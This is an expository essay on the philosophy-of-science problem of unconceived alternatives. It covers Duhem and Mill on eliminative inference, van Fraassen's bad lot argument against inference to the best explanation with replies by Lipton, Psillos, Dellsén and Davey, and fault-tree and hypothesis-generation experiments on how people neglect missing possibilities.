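# The problem of unconceived alternatives in theory choice

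## Choosing among theories, and the alternatives nobody has thought of

The problem of unconceived alternatives is a problem in the philosophy of science about how far to trust the theories that scientists accept. Scientists compare the theories that people have proposed and accept the one that does best. If nobody has thought of the true theory, scientists will not find it by comparing theories, however careful they are. The philosopher Kyle Stanford gave the problem its name and its best-known defence in the 2000s, but the worry is much older. A nineteenth-century dispute about light is a good introduction to it.

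Isaac Newton and his followers held that light consists of tiny projectiles, while Christiaan Huygens, and later Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel, held that it consists of vibrations in a medium called the ether. Both theories explained why a ray bends when it enters water, but Newton's explanation required light to travel faster in water than in air, and the wave explanation required it to travel more slowly. In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the two speeds with a rotating mirror and concluded that light is slower in water. François Arago, who had proposed the test, thought such a result would settle what light is. By his reasoning, light is either a body or a wave, and Foucault had apparently shown that it is not a body, so it must be a wave.

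The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, accepted the measurement and rejected the conclusion. In geometry, proof by contradiction works because a theorem and its denial leave no third possibility. "Light is a swarm of projectiles" and "light is a vibration of the ether" do leave one, since both could be false. Duhem even had a candidate to hand: James Clerk Maxwell had shown that light might equally well be a periodic electrical disturbance. To turn the refutation of one hypothesis into a proof of the other, someone would have to list every hypothesis that could cover the phenomena, and "the physicist is never sure he has exhausted all the imaginable assumptions". (Maxwell's light is still a wave of a sort, so one might feel that Arago was nearly right. How much "nearly" is worth is one of the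 things realists and their critics argue about.)

### Inferring a theory by ruling out its rivals

Philosophers call the decision which of several competing theories to accept, given the evidence, *theory choice*. Arago's way of making it is *eliminative inference*: accepting a hypothesis because its known competitors have turned out false or improbable. In its strict form the argument runs

H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ; not H₂, …, not Hₙ; therefore H₁.

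The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the first premise, that the list contains the truth. If the rivals become merely improbable, the conclusion is only probable too, and it still depends on that premise.

Sometimes there is good reason to think the list of alternatives is complete. John Stuart Mill, whose *A System of Logic* first appeared in 1843, gave Newton's work on the planets as an example. Newton already knew that some force keeps a planet from moving in a straight line, but not the force's direction. He proved that a force directed at the Sun makes the planet sweep out equal areas in equal times, as Kepler had found it does, and that a force in any other direction would not. His proof covered every alternative because the possible directions form a known range.

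Mill thought the ether was a different matter, because there the cause itself was a conjecture and nothing fixed the range of conjectures. Two conflicting hypotheses can sometimes both account tolerably well for all the known facts, he observed, and there are probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive" because nothing in our experience resembles them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes this passage as an early and clear statement of the difficulty. (Kyle Stanford wrote the entry; the encyclopedia takes its name from the university.)

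Unlike elimination, *inference to the best explanation* (IBE) doesn't require evidence that refutes the competing hypotheses. We accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its known competitors do. A doctor reasons this way when settling on the diagnosis that best accounts for a patient's symptoms. But the doctor can compare only the diagnoses they have considered, so IBE, like elimination, can lead to the wrong conclusion when the correct hypothesis isn't among those considered.

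### Accepting a theory and believing it

How much an unconceived rival would matter depends on what accepting a theory involves. *Scientific realism* is the view that we are justified in believing our successful theories approximately true, including their claims about unobservable things such as electrons. *Instrumentalism* is the view that people can rely on a theory for prediction and control without believing it true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* traces the dispute to the beginnings of modern science, when Cardinal Bellarmine was willing to treat Copernicus's Sun-centred system as a useful device for describing the heavens, while Galileo insisted that the planets really go round the Sun.

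The present-day debate is mostly about justification. According to Tulodziecki's *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (2025), both sides take talk of Higgs bosons to be literally about Higgs bosons, but they disagree over whether a theory's success justifies believing it. Realists argue that the best explanation of a theory's success is that the theory is mostly right. This argument is itself an inference to the best explanation (IBE), which is one reason doubts about IBE matter so much to this debate.

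Realists say *approximately* true because few of them think any current theory is exactly right. Roughly, a theory is approximately true if its main claims are correct or close to correct, though philosophers have no agreed measure of closeness. Kepler's laws are an easy case. Duhem points out that if Newton's theory is correct, Kepler's laws must be false, because the planets pull on one another and on the Sun. But the Sun is so much heavier than the planets that the laws are only slightly wrong about the shape of an orbit, and Kepler and his contemporaries could not have detected the error. It is much harder to say whether a theory of light as vibrations in an ether is approximately true if there is no ether.

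Unconceived alternatives seem to threaten instrumentalists less than realists. If an unknown theory would predict the same observations as the present one, the present one remains just as useful. But an unknown theory might also fit everything observed so far and predict different future observations, which would make it risky to rely on the present theory's predictions. Critics have raised this objection against Bas van Fraassen, whose constructive empiricism requires belief only in a theory's claims about observable things. He replies that this belief carries some risk, but less than belief in the whole theory, and that it is the least we need to make full use of the theory.

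### Two ways the evidence can fall short

Evidence *underdetermines* a belief when it does not settle whether to hold it. The term covers two largely unrelated difficulties, and Duhem raised both in discussing Foucault.

One kind of underdetermination concerns what to give up after a failed prediction. Newton's claim that light consists of projectiles does not by itself imply any speed in water. The prediction also needs assumptions about how water acts on the projectiles, and the test needs further assumptions about the instruments. When the prediction fails, at least one of these claims or assumptions is false, but the experiment does not show which. Duhem thought that physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had wanted to. Philosophers call this *holist* underdetermination, because hypotheses can be tested only in groups.

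Astronomers twice faced a planetary orbit that did not fit Newton's theory. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth should be, and observers found Neptune in 1846. In 1859 Leverrier tried the same repair for an irregularity in Mercury's orbit and predicted a planet called Vulcan. This time there was no extra planet and Newton's theory was wrong; Einstein's general relativity later accounted for the orbit. Leverrier could not have known from the two anomalies alone that he should treat them differently.

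The other difficulty arises even when no prediction has failed. Evidence that supports one theory may support another just as well, which philosophers call *contrastive* underdetermination. Any finite set of points on a graph lies on infinitely many curves, and adding points rules out infinitely many of them but still leaves infinitely many. Scientists do not choose theories by drawing curves, so the comparison shows little about actual science, but it does show how the two difficulties differ. A scientist who knew exactly which assumption to blame for a failed prediction would still not know how many theories fit the data. The problem of unconceived alternatives is a problem of contrastive underdetermination.

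### Rivals that agree forever, and rivals that agree for now

For much of the later twentieth century, philosophers who worried about contrastive underdetermination looked for *empirically equivalent* theories, meaning incompatible theories with exactly the same observable consequences. Van Fraassen's example uses Newton's laws, which give the same observable motions whether the whole universe is at rest in absolute space or moving through it at a constant velocity. No measurement could therefore decide between the two hypotheses.

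Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied in 1991 that two theories can agree on every observation without being equally well supported. If a cold clears up after several days of drinking coffee, the hypothesis that coffee cures colds has made a correct prediction, but the recovery does not support it. And a theory can gain support from evidence it does not imply, through a broader theory that other findings confirm. Laudan and Leplin also argued that equivalence is always relative to a time, since new instruments and background knowledge can later give the two theories different consequences.

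Convincing examples of equivalent theories are also scarce, and nearly all come from highly mathematical physics. Some philosophers therefore tried to find a formula that would generate a rival to every theory. For any theory T, one such rival is that T is false but its observable consequences are true. Another is that the world behaves according to T when someone is observing it and differently otherwise. André Kukla, who defended constructions like these, also imagined powerful beings who arrange our experience so that T merely appears true.

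Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, sets all of these aside as versions of Descartes's evil demon. Anyone persuaded by the demon has as much reason to doubt that there are tables as to doubt that there are electrons, and so has no special reason to doubt physics. Stanford also dismisses the drifting universe, because it only adds to Newton's theory a claim about absolute velocity for which, according to the theory itself, nobody could have evidence. A sensible Newtonian can drop the claim and keep the rest, and even a Newtonian who held the wrong version would be right about nearly everything else. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Stanford extends the diagnosis to a universe that shrinks continuously while its physical constants change in ways that hide the shrinking.

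Tulodziecki seems right that there is a trade-off here. A method general enough to guarantee a rival for every theory produces rivals that have nothing particular to do with science, but we have no guarantee that there are rivals that would worry a scientist.

Stanford instead uses a weaker relation between rivals, which Lawrence Sklar described in 1975. In *transient* underdetermination, present evidence supports two or more theories about equally, but later evidence could favor one over the others. Vogel (1992) gives an example in *Sklar on Methodological Conservatism*. A physicist called Larry finds noise in the signal going to a measuring device. Fluctuations in the surrounding magnetic field would produce this kind of noise, and Larry can think of no other cause, so Larry concludes that the magnetic field is responsible. Later it occurs to Larry that a vibrating component would produce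 the same noise, and there is no more reason to suspect one cause than the other.

Sklar proposed that it is unreasonable to abandon a belief merely because an equally well-supported rival exists. Vogel disagrees, and thinks that Larry should now have no opinion about the source. Vogel's view seems better, but it raises an awkward question about whether Larry's belief was reasonable the day before, when he had the same evidence and the vibration hypothesis fitted it just as well, but nobody had thought of it. The vibration hypothesis was then an *unconceived alternative*, meaning a serious rival that the available evidence supports but that nobody has yet thought of. Even if such a rival is false, it is a problem when the evidence gives no good reason to prefer the current theory.

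Larry could not have suspended judgement the day before because of a hypothesis that had not occurred to anyone. Philip Kitcher made this point about science generally, arguing that scientists need to consider whether a rival should shake their confidence only once someone has produced it. Any theory could have a rival nobody has thought of, so if that bare possibility were enough to defeat one theory, it would defeat all of them. Anyone who wants to use unconceived alternatives against present theories therefore needs positive grounds for expecting them. Sklar asked in the title of a 1981 paper whether unborn hypotheses have rights. In 1989 van Fraassen raised the worry against IBE, warning that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. In the 2001 paper and the book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford offered the history of science as the positive grounds, arguing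 that transient underdetermination by theories nobody had yet imagined has been the usual condition of past science. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* gives an example: general relativity can explain all the data Newton had, and nobody conceived of it until the twentieth century.

### What makes an alternative serious

The argument must restrict what counts as an alternative, or hypotheses about deceiving demons would count too. Here a *serious alternative* is a rival that working scientists would consider a real scientific option. It has to differ from the accepted theory in substance, not just in wording, and the evidence has to support it reasonably well.

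Stanford's condition for trusting an eliminative inference is that we can be reasonably sure we have considered all the most "likely, plausible, or reasonable" alternatives. Konstantinou (2022), in a set of seminar notes titled *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, complains that these words are vague and that the argument needs to specify which possibilities are close enough to count. The complaint is fair, since some cases will be borderline and scientists of different periods have drawn the line in different places. But general relativity is clearly close enough to count and Descartes's demon clearly is not, and much of the dispute is about cases as clear as these.

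### Bayes' rule

Many of the arguments about unconceived alternatives are arguments about probability, and they use one piece of mathematics. Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to revise the probability of a hypothesis H on learning evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of H before the evidence comes in. P(E | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if H is true. P(H | E) is the *posterior*, the probability of H once the evidence is in. We get P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adding up the results.

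Suppose Larry gives the magnetic field and the vibration a prior of 0.5 each, then shields the device against magnetic fields and finds that the noise persists. Say this result has a probability of 0.1 if the field is the source and 0.9 if the vibration is. Then P(E) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, and the posterior for the vibration is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

Now suppose that a faulty power supply could also cause the noise, that shielding would make no difference to it, and that Larry had thought of it at the start and given all three sources equal priors. After the same experiment, the vibration and the power supply would each have a probability of about 47%. The vibration would still be nine times as probable as the magnetic field, but its absolute probability would be lower. It reached 90% before only because the two priors added up to 1, which left no probability for any other cause. Larry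 could have set some aside for "neither of these", which philosophers call the *catch-all hypothesis*, but would then have needed a likelihood for it, which is the probability that the noise persists given a cause that Larry has not thought of.

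## From best available theory to probably true theory

When Larry's list grew from two possible causes to three, the vibration stayed nine times as probable as the magnetic field, but its own probability fell from 90% to about 47%. The nine-to-one ratio measures *comparative* support, or how much better the evidence supports one theory than another. The 47% measures *absolute* support, or how probable a theory is on the evidence. Scientists can assess comparative support by testing their theories against each other, but they need absolute support before they can believe one. Van Fraassen argued in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that scientists cannot use IBE to infer absolute support from comparative support.

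### The bad lot argument

The argument has four premises:

1. IBE selects the best of the hypotheses that people have actually proposed.
2. To believe a hypothesis is at least to think it more likely true than not.
3. The best hypothesis in a set can be more likely true than not only if the truth is more likely than not to be in the set.
4. Comparing the members of a set with one another gives no reason to think that the truth is among them.

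Being the best available theory is therefore not enough to justify belief. Comparing candidate theories does not establish that the true one is among them, so our choice "may well be the best of a bad lot", where a *bad lot* is a set of candidates that does not include the true theory. This argument would apply even if people judged explanations perfectly.

Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, thought the argument fails, but his version of it makes a large concession to scientists. This is the *ranking premise*, that scientists reliably place more probable theories above less probable ones, so the true theory will probably come first if it is among those they consider. The *no-privilege premise* is that scientists have no reason to think their way of generating theories is likely to produce a true one. Believing the top-ranked theory would then be like expecting Jones to win the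 Olympics when all one knows is that Jones is the fastest miler in Britain.

Suppose that scientists pick the true theory 95% of the time when it is in the set, and let q be the probability that it is in the set. They cannot pick it when it isn't there, so

P(the chosen theory is true) = 0.95 × q

This exceeds one half only if q exceeds 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The chosen theory has a probability of about 86% if q is 0.9, and 19% if q is 0.2. Better judgement helps little. With q at 0.5, replacing the 95% reliable judges with infallible ones raises the probability from 47.5% to 50%.

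A high q is not sufficient either. Van Fraassen imagines being fairly sure that one of the first six horses will win a race, and thinking that No. 1 is the best of them. It doesn't follow that No. 1 will probably win, because the six might have a 90% chance between them and No. 1 only 25%.

The argument also differs from the underdetermination arguments in the previous section. Lipton points out that a tie between equally supported theories would remain even if scientists knew every possible theory, whereas underconsideration would disappear. The bad lot argument also doesn't require a tie, since an unconceived theory might be better supported than the best available one.

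Critics often take van Fraassen to be claiming that q is low. Stathis Psillos, a leading defender of scientific realism, did so in 1996. So does Shaffer (2021) in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, which gives van Fraassen's argument the first premise that the truth is always more likely to lie among the unconsidered hypotheses. In *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997), van Fraassen and three co-authors, including Ladyman and Douven, reply to Psillos that "may well be" does not mean "probably is". The critic of IBE doesn't have to show that q is below one half, because the defender has to give some reason for thinking it is above.

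### Privilege, force majeure and retrenchment

Van Fraassen considers three replies on behalf of IBE. The one he calls *privilege* is a direct attempt to raise q by claiming that humans are naturally disposed to think of the right hypotheses. One might appeal to evolution and say that our ancestors' survival shows their minds were fitted to the world. But natural selection works on what has already helped or harmed, and a new theory has to be right about things that made no difference to anyone's survival. Alvin Plantinga suggested instead that a God who made us in his image would have made us good at guessing. Van Fraassen replies that such a God might have equipped us to tell love from lust but not to speculate about quarks. These answers seem to show that our origins give us no reason to think q is high, though they don't show that it is low.

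The *force majeure* argument is that scientists must work with some theory, so they have to choose among the ones they have. Van Fraassen accepts this but denies that it has anything to do with belief. If a princess must open one of N doors, and there are tigers behind all but one, her choice shows only that she gave that door at least a 1/N chance of leading to freedom. If there might be a tiger behind every door, it doesn't show even that. A scientist who stakes a career on the best available theory may be in the same position, and need not think the career wasted if the theory turns out false, since Newton's theory was false and his career was not wasted. This reply leaves q unchanged and replaces belief with a decision about what to work on.

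*Retrenchment* replaces the inference to truth with the more modest claim that explanatory power is a sign of truth, so that a good explanation deserves a higher probability than it would otherwise have. But that higher probability may still be below one half, so the retrencher also has to say how high it is.

Van Fraassen offers a much more aggressive argument against one form of retrenchment. Many theories, he argues, most of them never formulated, explain the evidence at least as well as our best one. They contradict one another, so most are false. We know nothing relevant about our own theory except that it belongs to this class, so we should treat it as a random member, and therefore as probably false. David Armstrong, a realist about laws of nature, supposed that van Fraassen was having a bit of fun. Van Fraassen more or less admitted it, saying that he knew what was wrong with the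 argument but that defenders of IBE were in no position to object.

They can dispute that all these rivals exist. Ladyman and colleagues concede that van Fraassen "overplays his hand" here, and argue instead from the mere possibility of equally good rivals, with some real examples from physics. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, answers that a mere possibility does not defeat a belief. He adds that logic guarantees many theories that *entail* the evidence, but a theory with an idle clause added entails the evidence without explaining it as well as the original. Iranzo seems right. The random-member argument would show that q is very low if its premise were true, but nobody has established the premise.

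Retrenchers have to explain why theories with explanatory virtues are more likely to be true. J. J. C. Smart proposed that the universe is probably simple, and that simple explanations are therefore more probable. Van Fraassen replies that a simple whole can have complicated parts. For example, the living descendants of Geoffrey of Monmouth are easy to specify if one may mention Geoffrey, but almost impossible to specify by blood type and present address. A science that studies only part of a simple universe may therefore need a complicated theory. Van Fraassen also argues that people who give explanatory theories more probability than Bayes' rule does after the evidence comes in can end up accepting a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. Lipton thinks this argument is flawed, and it does not concern missing theories anyway.

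### A theory against its own negation

Comparing a theory T with its negation, not-T, seems to be an easy way to make q equal to 1, since one of the two must be true. Lipton points out that scientists do make such comparisons, for instance when they ask whether some entity exists or whether X causes Y. If they can rank T above not-T, they have found that T is more likely true than not. The comparison then gives T absolute support, and they don't have to list its rivals.

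Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, objects that people who use IBE cannot compare a hypothesis with its negation. Suppose you come home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. A break-in would explain all this, while the hypothesis that there was no break-in explains none of it, because it doesn't say what happened instead. The break-in hypothesis therefore wins trivially, but so would any other hypothesis that explains the mess, however silly, if it were compared with its own negation.

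Comparing their probabilities instead requires a likelihood for "no break-in", which depends on what else might have caused the mess and how probable each of those causes is. If T is the only theory anyone has formulated, not-T is the catch-all hypothesis, and its likelihood is the number Larry was missing. So Lipton's pair does make q equal to 1, but it also makes the 95% unbelievable. A judge who ranks T against not-T that accurately must already be able to tell how probable T is.

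### Background theories, which were once the best available

Lipton had another, more serious reply. He argued that if the ranking premise is true, the no-privilege premise must be false. Scientists rank new theories with the help of *background theories*, the ones they already accept, which they use to interpret their instruments, describe their data and judge which new proposals are plausible. If most of these background theories were not even approximately true, they would distort the rankings, so reliable rankers must have background theories that are mostly close to the truth. But today's background theories were themselves chosen in earlier rankings. They could not be mostly close to the truth unless the truth, or something near it, had usually been among the candidates. Anyone who grants scientists their 95% must therefore also grant them a high q.

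Psillos used background theories slightly differently. He argued that what scientists already know rules out most of the hypotheses that fit the data before they compare any. Fresnel, for example, had already accepted that light is a wave and was choosing between accounts of how light waves vibrate. If the background theories are true, the few candidates left will be good ones.

Psillos relied on the background theories being true, and Iranzo objects that this only moves the question back. Scientists chose those theories from earlier sets of candidates, which still earlier background theories had narrowed down, and one can ask of each set why it should have contained the truth. Iranzo also notes that background theories can rule out the right hypothesis. Einstein's proposal that light comes in discrete quanta, for example, contradicted the wave theory physicists then took for granted. Ladyman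 and colleagues add that the usual arguments for believing background theories are themselves inferences to the best explanation, so a critic of IBE will not accept them.

Psillos replied that van Fraassen has the same problem. On van Fraassen's view, accepting a theory still means believing it *empirically adequate*, or right about everything observable, including what no one has yet observed. He therefore also needs a reason to think that the set contains a theory that good. Ladyman and colleagues answer that only one theory is true while many may be empirically adequate, so the set is more likely to contain an empirically adequate one. In the terms used here, q for empirical adequacy is at least as high as q for truth. That is correct, but it gives no reason to think that either is above one half, and Lipton had already observed that the bad lot argument works against van Fraassen's position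 if it works at all. Ladyman and colleagues come close to agreeing. They say that van Fraassen accepts the scepticism that follows from rejecting IBE, and regards beliefs that go beyond the evidence as rationally permitted but never rationally required.

Lipton's own argument starts from the reliability of the ranking, which the sceptic had granted, rather than from the truth of the background theories. Dellsén replies that "reliable" could mean that scientists rank theories accurately by how well their total evidence supports them, or by how close the theories are to the truth. The two rankings can differ when the evidence is misleading. In the early twentieth century, geologists' evidence arguably favoured fixed continents over Alfred Wegener's drifting ones, partly because continents did not seem able to move as fast as his theory required. A geologist who ranked Wegener's theory second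 was reliable in the evidential sense but wrong about which theory was closer to the truth. Van Fraassen granted reliability in the evidential sense, which scientists could have even if their background theories were badly mistaken. Reliability about the truth does require good background theories, but no sceptic needs to grant that scientists have this kind of reliability.

This exposes a problem in the worked example. The 95% is reliability about the truth, so a sceptic who uses it has conceded what Lipton needs. But the sceptic can withdraw the concession, which makes the realist's position harder to defend. If scientists pick the true theory only 70% of the time when it is among their candidates, q must exceed 0.71 before belief is justified. Lipton thought that withdrawing the concession would not help the sceptic, because even moderately reliable rankers could not end up with theories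 arbitrarily far from the truth. But a background that is not wildly wrong might still leave q below 0.71, and one can trust scientists to weigh their evidence properly while doubting that the evidence favours the true theory in a particular field.

Iranzo raises a different objection to inferring a good background from good rankings. Scientists seldom compare more than two or three theories at once, and with two candidates a coin toss would rank the better one first half the time. Iranzo allows that Lipton could reply that a long run of successes would be hard to put down to chance. But such a run would support only a general presumption in favour of science, and we still would not know which of the winning theories to believe.

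K. Brad Wray, who defended the underconsideration argument against Lipton in 2008, later restated the no-privilege premise as the claim that scientists are not especially prone to develop theories that are true about unobservable things. Mizrahi, in *The Argument from Underconsideration and Relative Realism*, replies that scientists improve because they learn from their predecessors' mistakes and have better instruments and larger collaborations. Chefs also get better with training, so their lack of a special culinary gift is no reason to think that the best dessert in a competition is probably not delicious.

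Mizrahi has a good reason for thinking that q has risen, but q could rise from 0.1 to 0.3 and the best theory would still probably be false. The comparison with chefs also leaves out that the judges can taste the dessert. They find out directly whether it is delicious, and nobody can check a theory about unobservable things in that way. (Wray supports the premise partly by pointing to how earlier scientists fared, which is evidence about q of a kind that later sections examine.)

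### Whether IBE is to blame

Schupbach (2013) argues in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?* that a low q is not a flaw in IBE. He does not try to raise q, but points out that every form of inference gives bad results when its inputs are bad. *Modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", often leads to a false conclusion if A is false, but nobody counts this against the rule. Logicians assess it by assuming that the premises are true and asking whether the conclusion follows. Schupbach thinks we should likewise assess IBE on the assumption that the set of hypotheses contains a true one, which IBE was never supposed to guarantee.

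The comparison with modus ponens breaks down, as Dellsén shows with an example adapted from van Fraassen. I hear scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and my cheese disappears. The only explanations that occur to me are an elaborate prank, a simultaneous bout of hallucination and memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these. Both premises are true, since I did hear the noises and the prank is the best explanation I have thought of. The conclusion that it was a prank is still improbable, because the cause is probably a mouse, which I haven't considered. Modus ponens never leads from true premises to a conclusion that is probably false. The false hypotheses in a bad lot don't make either premise false, because the inference only mentions them within a true premise.

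Schupbach might insist on assessing IBE as though one of the listed hypotheses were true. Dellsén replies that this standard would also approve of inferring that a source's tenth hypothesis is true because its other nine have turned out false. The inference is valid if we assume that at least one of the ten is true, but it means trusting the source because it has been wrong nine times.

Dellsén has the stronger argument here. Assuming a good lot means setting q equal to 1, but the value of q is what was in dispute. Schupbach himself doubts that anyone would believe the best available explanation without already being convinced that the true one was among the options, which is close to van Fraassen's own point. Schupbach also allows that the objection may succeed against the particular inferences that realists make, and those are the inferences that matter in the debate about science.

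### Drawing a weaker conclusion

If IBE as usually stated doesn't justify belief, its defenders can claim less for it. Dellsén suggests that its main use is to choose a *working hypothesis* around which to organise further research. This is close to what the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce meant by "abduction". A bad lot is no objection to this practice, because an investigator can do no better than to start from the best hypothesis available. Theo Kuipers had proposed concluding instead that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its known competitors. Mizrahi's relative realism is similar. Mizrahi argues that scientists improve, but accepts that theory evaluation is comparative and gives no good reason to think even the best theories are close to the truth.

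Shaffer argues that van Fraassen confuses two standards of rationality, one for ideal reasoners, who know every possible explanation, and one for real reasoners, who know only the explanations that people have formulated. By the second standard, it is rational to accept the best of the formulated explanations provisionally, until a better one turns up. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations of Inference to the Best Explanation*, replies that provisional acceptance isn't belief. We may be right to take string theory seriously as the best available account of quantum gravity, but that doesn't make it reasonable to believe that string theory is true.

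These weaker conclusions survive the bad lot argument because they don't depend on q. But Lipton gives a case in which they are not enough. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work. It isn't enough to know that it is more likely to work than any other drug, because all of them might be nearly useless. Researchers face a similar decision when they ask whether to keep developing their best theory as a working hypothesis or look for a better one.

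### Requiring more before the inference begins

The other way to repair IBE is to keep the conclusion and strengthen the premises. Many philosophers, including Alan Musgrave and Lipton, have required that the best explanation also be *good enough*. This would rule out the prank. Iranzo goes further and says that comparison isn't what matters, and that a theory with no known rival can deserve belief if it explains varied facts simply, by analogy with things we understand, and without much disturbance to what we already accept. But defenders of this approach have to say how good an explanation must be, and why an explanation that good is probably true. Dellsén, in *Explanatory Consolidation*, doubts that adding the requirement is enough by itself to solve the problem. Schupbach (2023), in *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations*, objects instead that such conditions restrict IBE absurdly.

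Davey puts the extra requirement on what the reasoner knows about the alternatives. He describes someone who wakes to a mess in a kitchen shared with two roommates and, being angry with one of them, blames that one without thinking of the other. Davey calls this an *easy* bad lot, because a little calm reflection would have produced the missing hypothesis. To exclude such cases, he requires a justified belief that the hypothesis is the best of all the *easily available* explanations, including those the reasoner could find by thinking a bit longer or asking a physicist.

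Some lots are bad however diligent the inquirers are. In the 1820s and 1830s, physicists could agree that Fresnel's wave theory was the best account of light they had and still reasonably decline to believe it, because it left some results unexplained. Davey therefore adds the condition that one must also be justified in believing that the hypothesis would *remain* the best easily available explanation if scientific inquiry freely continued. He argues that people who satisfy both conditions are justified in believing the hypothesis, and that no bad lot is a counterexample to this claim.

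Davey's rule does not itself raise q. Under it, people wait until they have reason to think that no better theory is coming, and that reason must come from elsewhere. Davey admits that whatever justifies such a belief might justify believing the hypothesis directly, which would make IBE unnecessary.

A theory can also remain the best available without being true. If our minds are unable to conceive the true theory, as Mill thought possible, a false one could remain the best available however long inquiry went on. In one of Davey's examples, a partial search of a little-known forest has turned up no sign of Bigfoot, and an asteroid then destroys the forest. No further evidence can now overturn the hypothesis that Bigfoot never lived there, and Davey accepts that, on his account, this makes it easier to be justified in believing it. That result is hard to accept, because destroying the forest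 does not make it more probable that Bigfoot never lived there.

Still, Davey is right that evidence can count against rivals nobody has thought of, and his best example comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A detective can rule out every suspect over six feet tall without examining them one by one. Jean Perrin used similar reasoning to investigate Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles suspended in a liquid. If anything outside the liquid were causing the motion, the particles would move in a coordinated pattern, which Perrin's experiments would almost certainly have revealed. They showed only uncoordinated motion. This result counted against every external cause, including those nobody had imagined, though it did not by itself show what was happening inside the liquid.

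Sometimes a field's basic assumptions supply the list. Quinn (2022), in *Phylogenetic Inference to the Best Explanation and the Bad Lot Argument*, makes this reply for biological systematics, the study of how species are related. If all the species being compared descend from a common ancestor, the candidate explanations are the possible family trees, and biologists can generate them methodically. For three species, if each split produces two branches, there are only three possible trees. Here q is high, as it was when Newton asked about the direction of a force, because the question fixes the range of answers. But biologists must still decide which features to compare and what counts as the same feature in two species. Quinn calls that the field's central problem, and listing every possible tree doesn't help solve it.

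## How people and research communities come to miss theories

Biologists who compare three species can write down every possible family tree before they look at any evidence. Most inquiries have no such procedure, so people have to think of the candidates themselves. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, using everyday problems for which the psychologists could list more answers than any one participant was likely to produce.

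### Why the car won't start

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they first published in 1978. They gave college students a *fault tree*, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, in this case the reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students instead received a pruned tree, with three of the named branches removed. Everyone read a warning that the named branches probably did not cover all the possibilities, and then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

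| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Pruned tree (29 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39.0% | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

Students with the pruned tree should have included the three missing causes under "all other problems", which would have raised that category's probability to 46.8%. They gave it 14% and assigned most of the missing probability to the causes they could see. Another 26 students, who saw only the branches pruned from that tree, gave "all other problems" 22.7% when it should have had 61.1%.

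The students judged battery trouble to be about 1.4 times as common as fuel trouble whichever tree they saw, but those who saw the pruned tree gave both causes far too high an absolute probability. Larry made the same mistake with the noisy measuring device.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) distinguishes three possible reasons for the mistake. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may be unsure which heading a cause belongs under, and so count a dead starter motor as a battery problem. Or they may trust the diagram, and assume that whoever drew it would have included anything important. Only the first reason bears directly on unconceived alternatives, though scientists could do something similar to the third if they assumed that a textbook's list of theories was complete.

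Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general account of such judgements in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of *support*, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

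People usually judge an event more probable when someone *unpacks* its description into particular cases. In one study, students put the probability that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. The longer description reminded people of more ways the same event could happen.

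The catch-all hypothesis is that none of the formulated theories is true. Nobody can unpack it into specific theories, because nobody knows which theories it contains. Tversky and Koehler's account therefore implies that when people compare a detailed theory with the catch-all, they will tend to give the catch-all too little support and the detailed theory too high a probability.

### How complete people think their lists are

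The students with the pruned tree were working from someone else's list. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) sums up three years of experiments at the University of Oklahoma in which participants mostly wrote their own. In a typical experiment, participants learned which courses a student had taken and listed the subjects the student might be majoring in. The experimenters had 166,858 enrolment records, from which they could calculate the probability that a list contained the right answer. This is in effect q, the probability that the truth is in the set.

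Participants scored low on q in these experiments. In one, students averaged 0.48 and the university's professional curriculum advisers averaged 0.51. Participants were told to leave out any subject with a probability below 2%, and someone who followed that instruction perfectly would have scored 0.89.

People also overestimated how complete their lists were, and gave too little probability to "all other hypotheses". When the experimenters asked them to name some of the hypotheses in that category, or showed them examples, their estimates became less extreme. This suggests that the students with the pruned tree erred partly because they failed to think of the alternatives, and not only because they trusted the diagram. In a follow-up study, people who had made their own lists overestimated their completeness even more than people who judged a list supplied by the experimenters. Gettys and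 colleagues suspect that those who made their own lists had already included most of the hypotheses they could think of, so they could think of few others for the "other" category.

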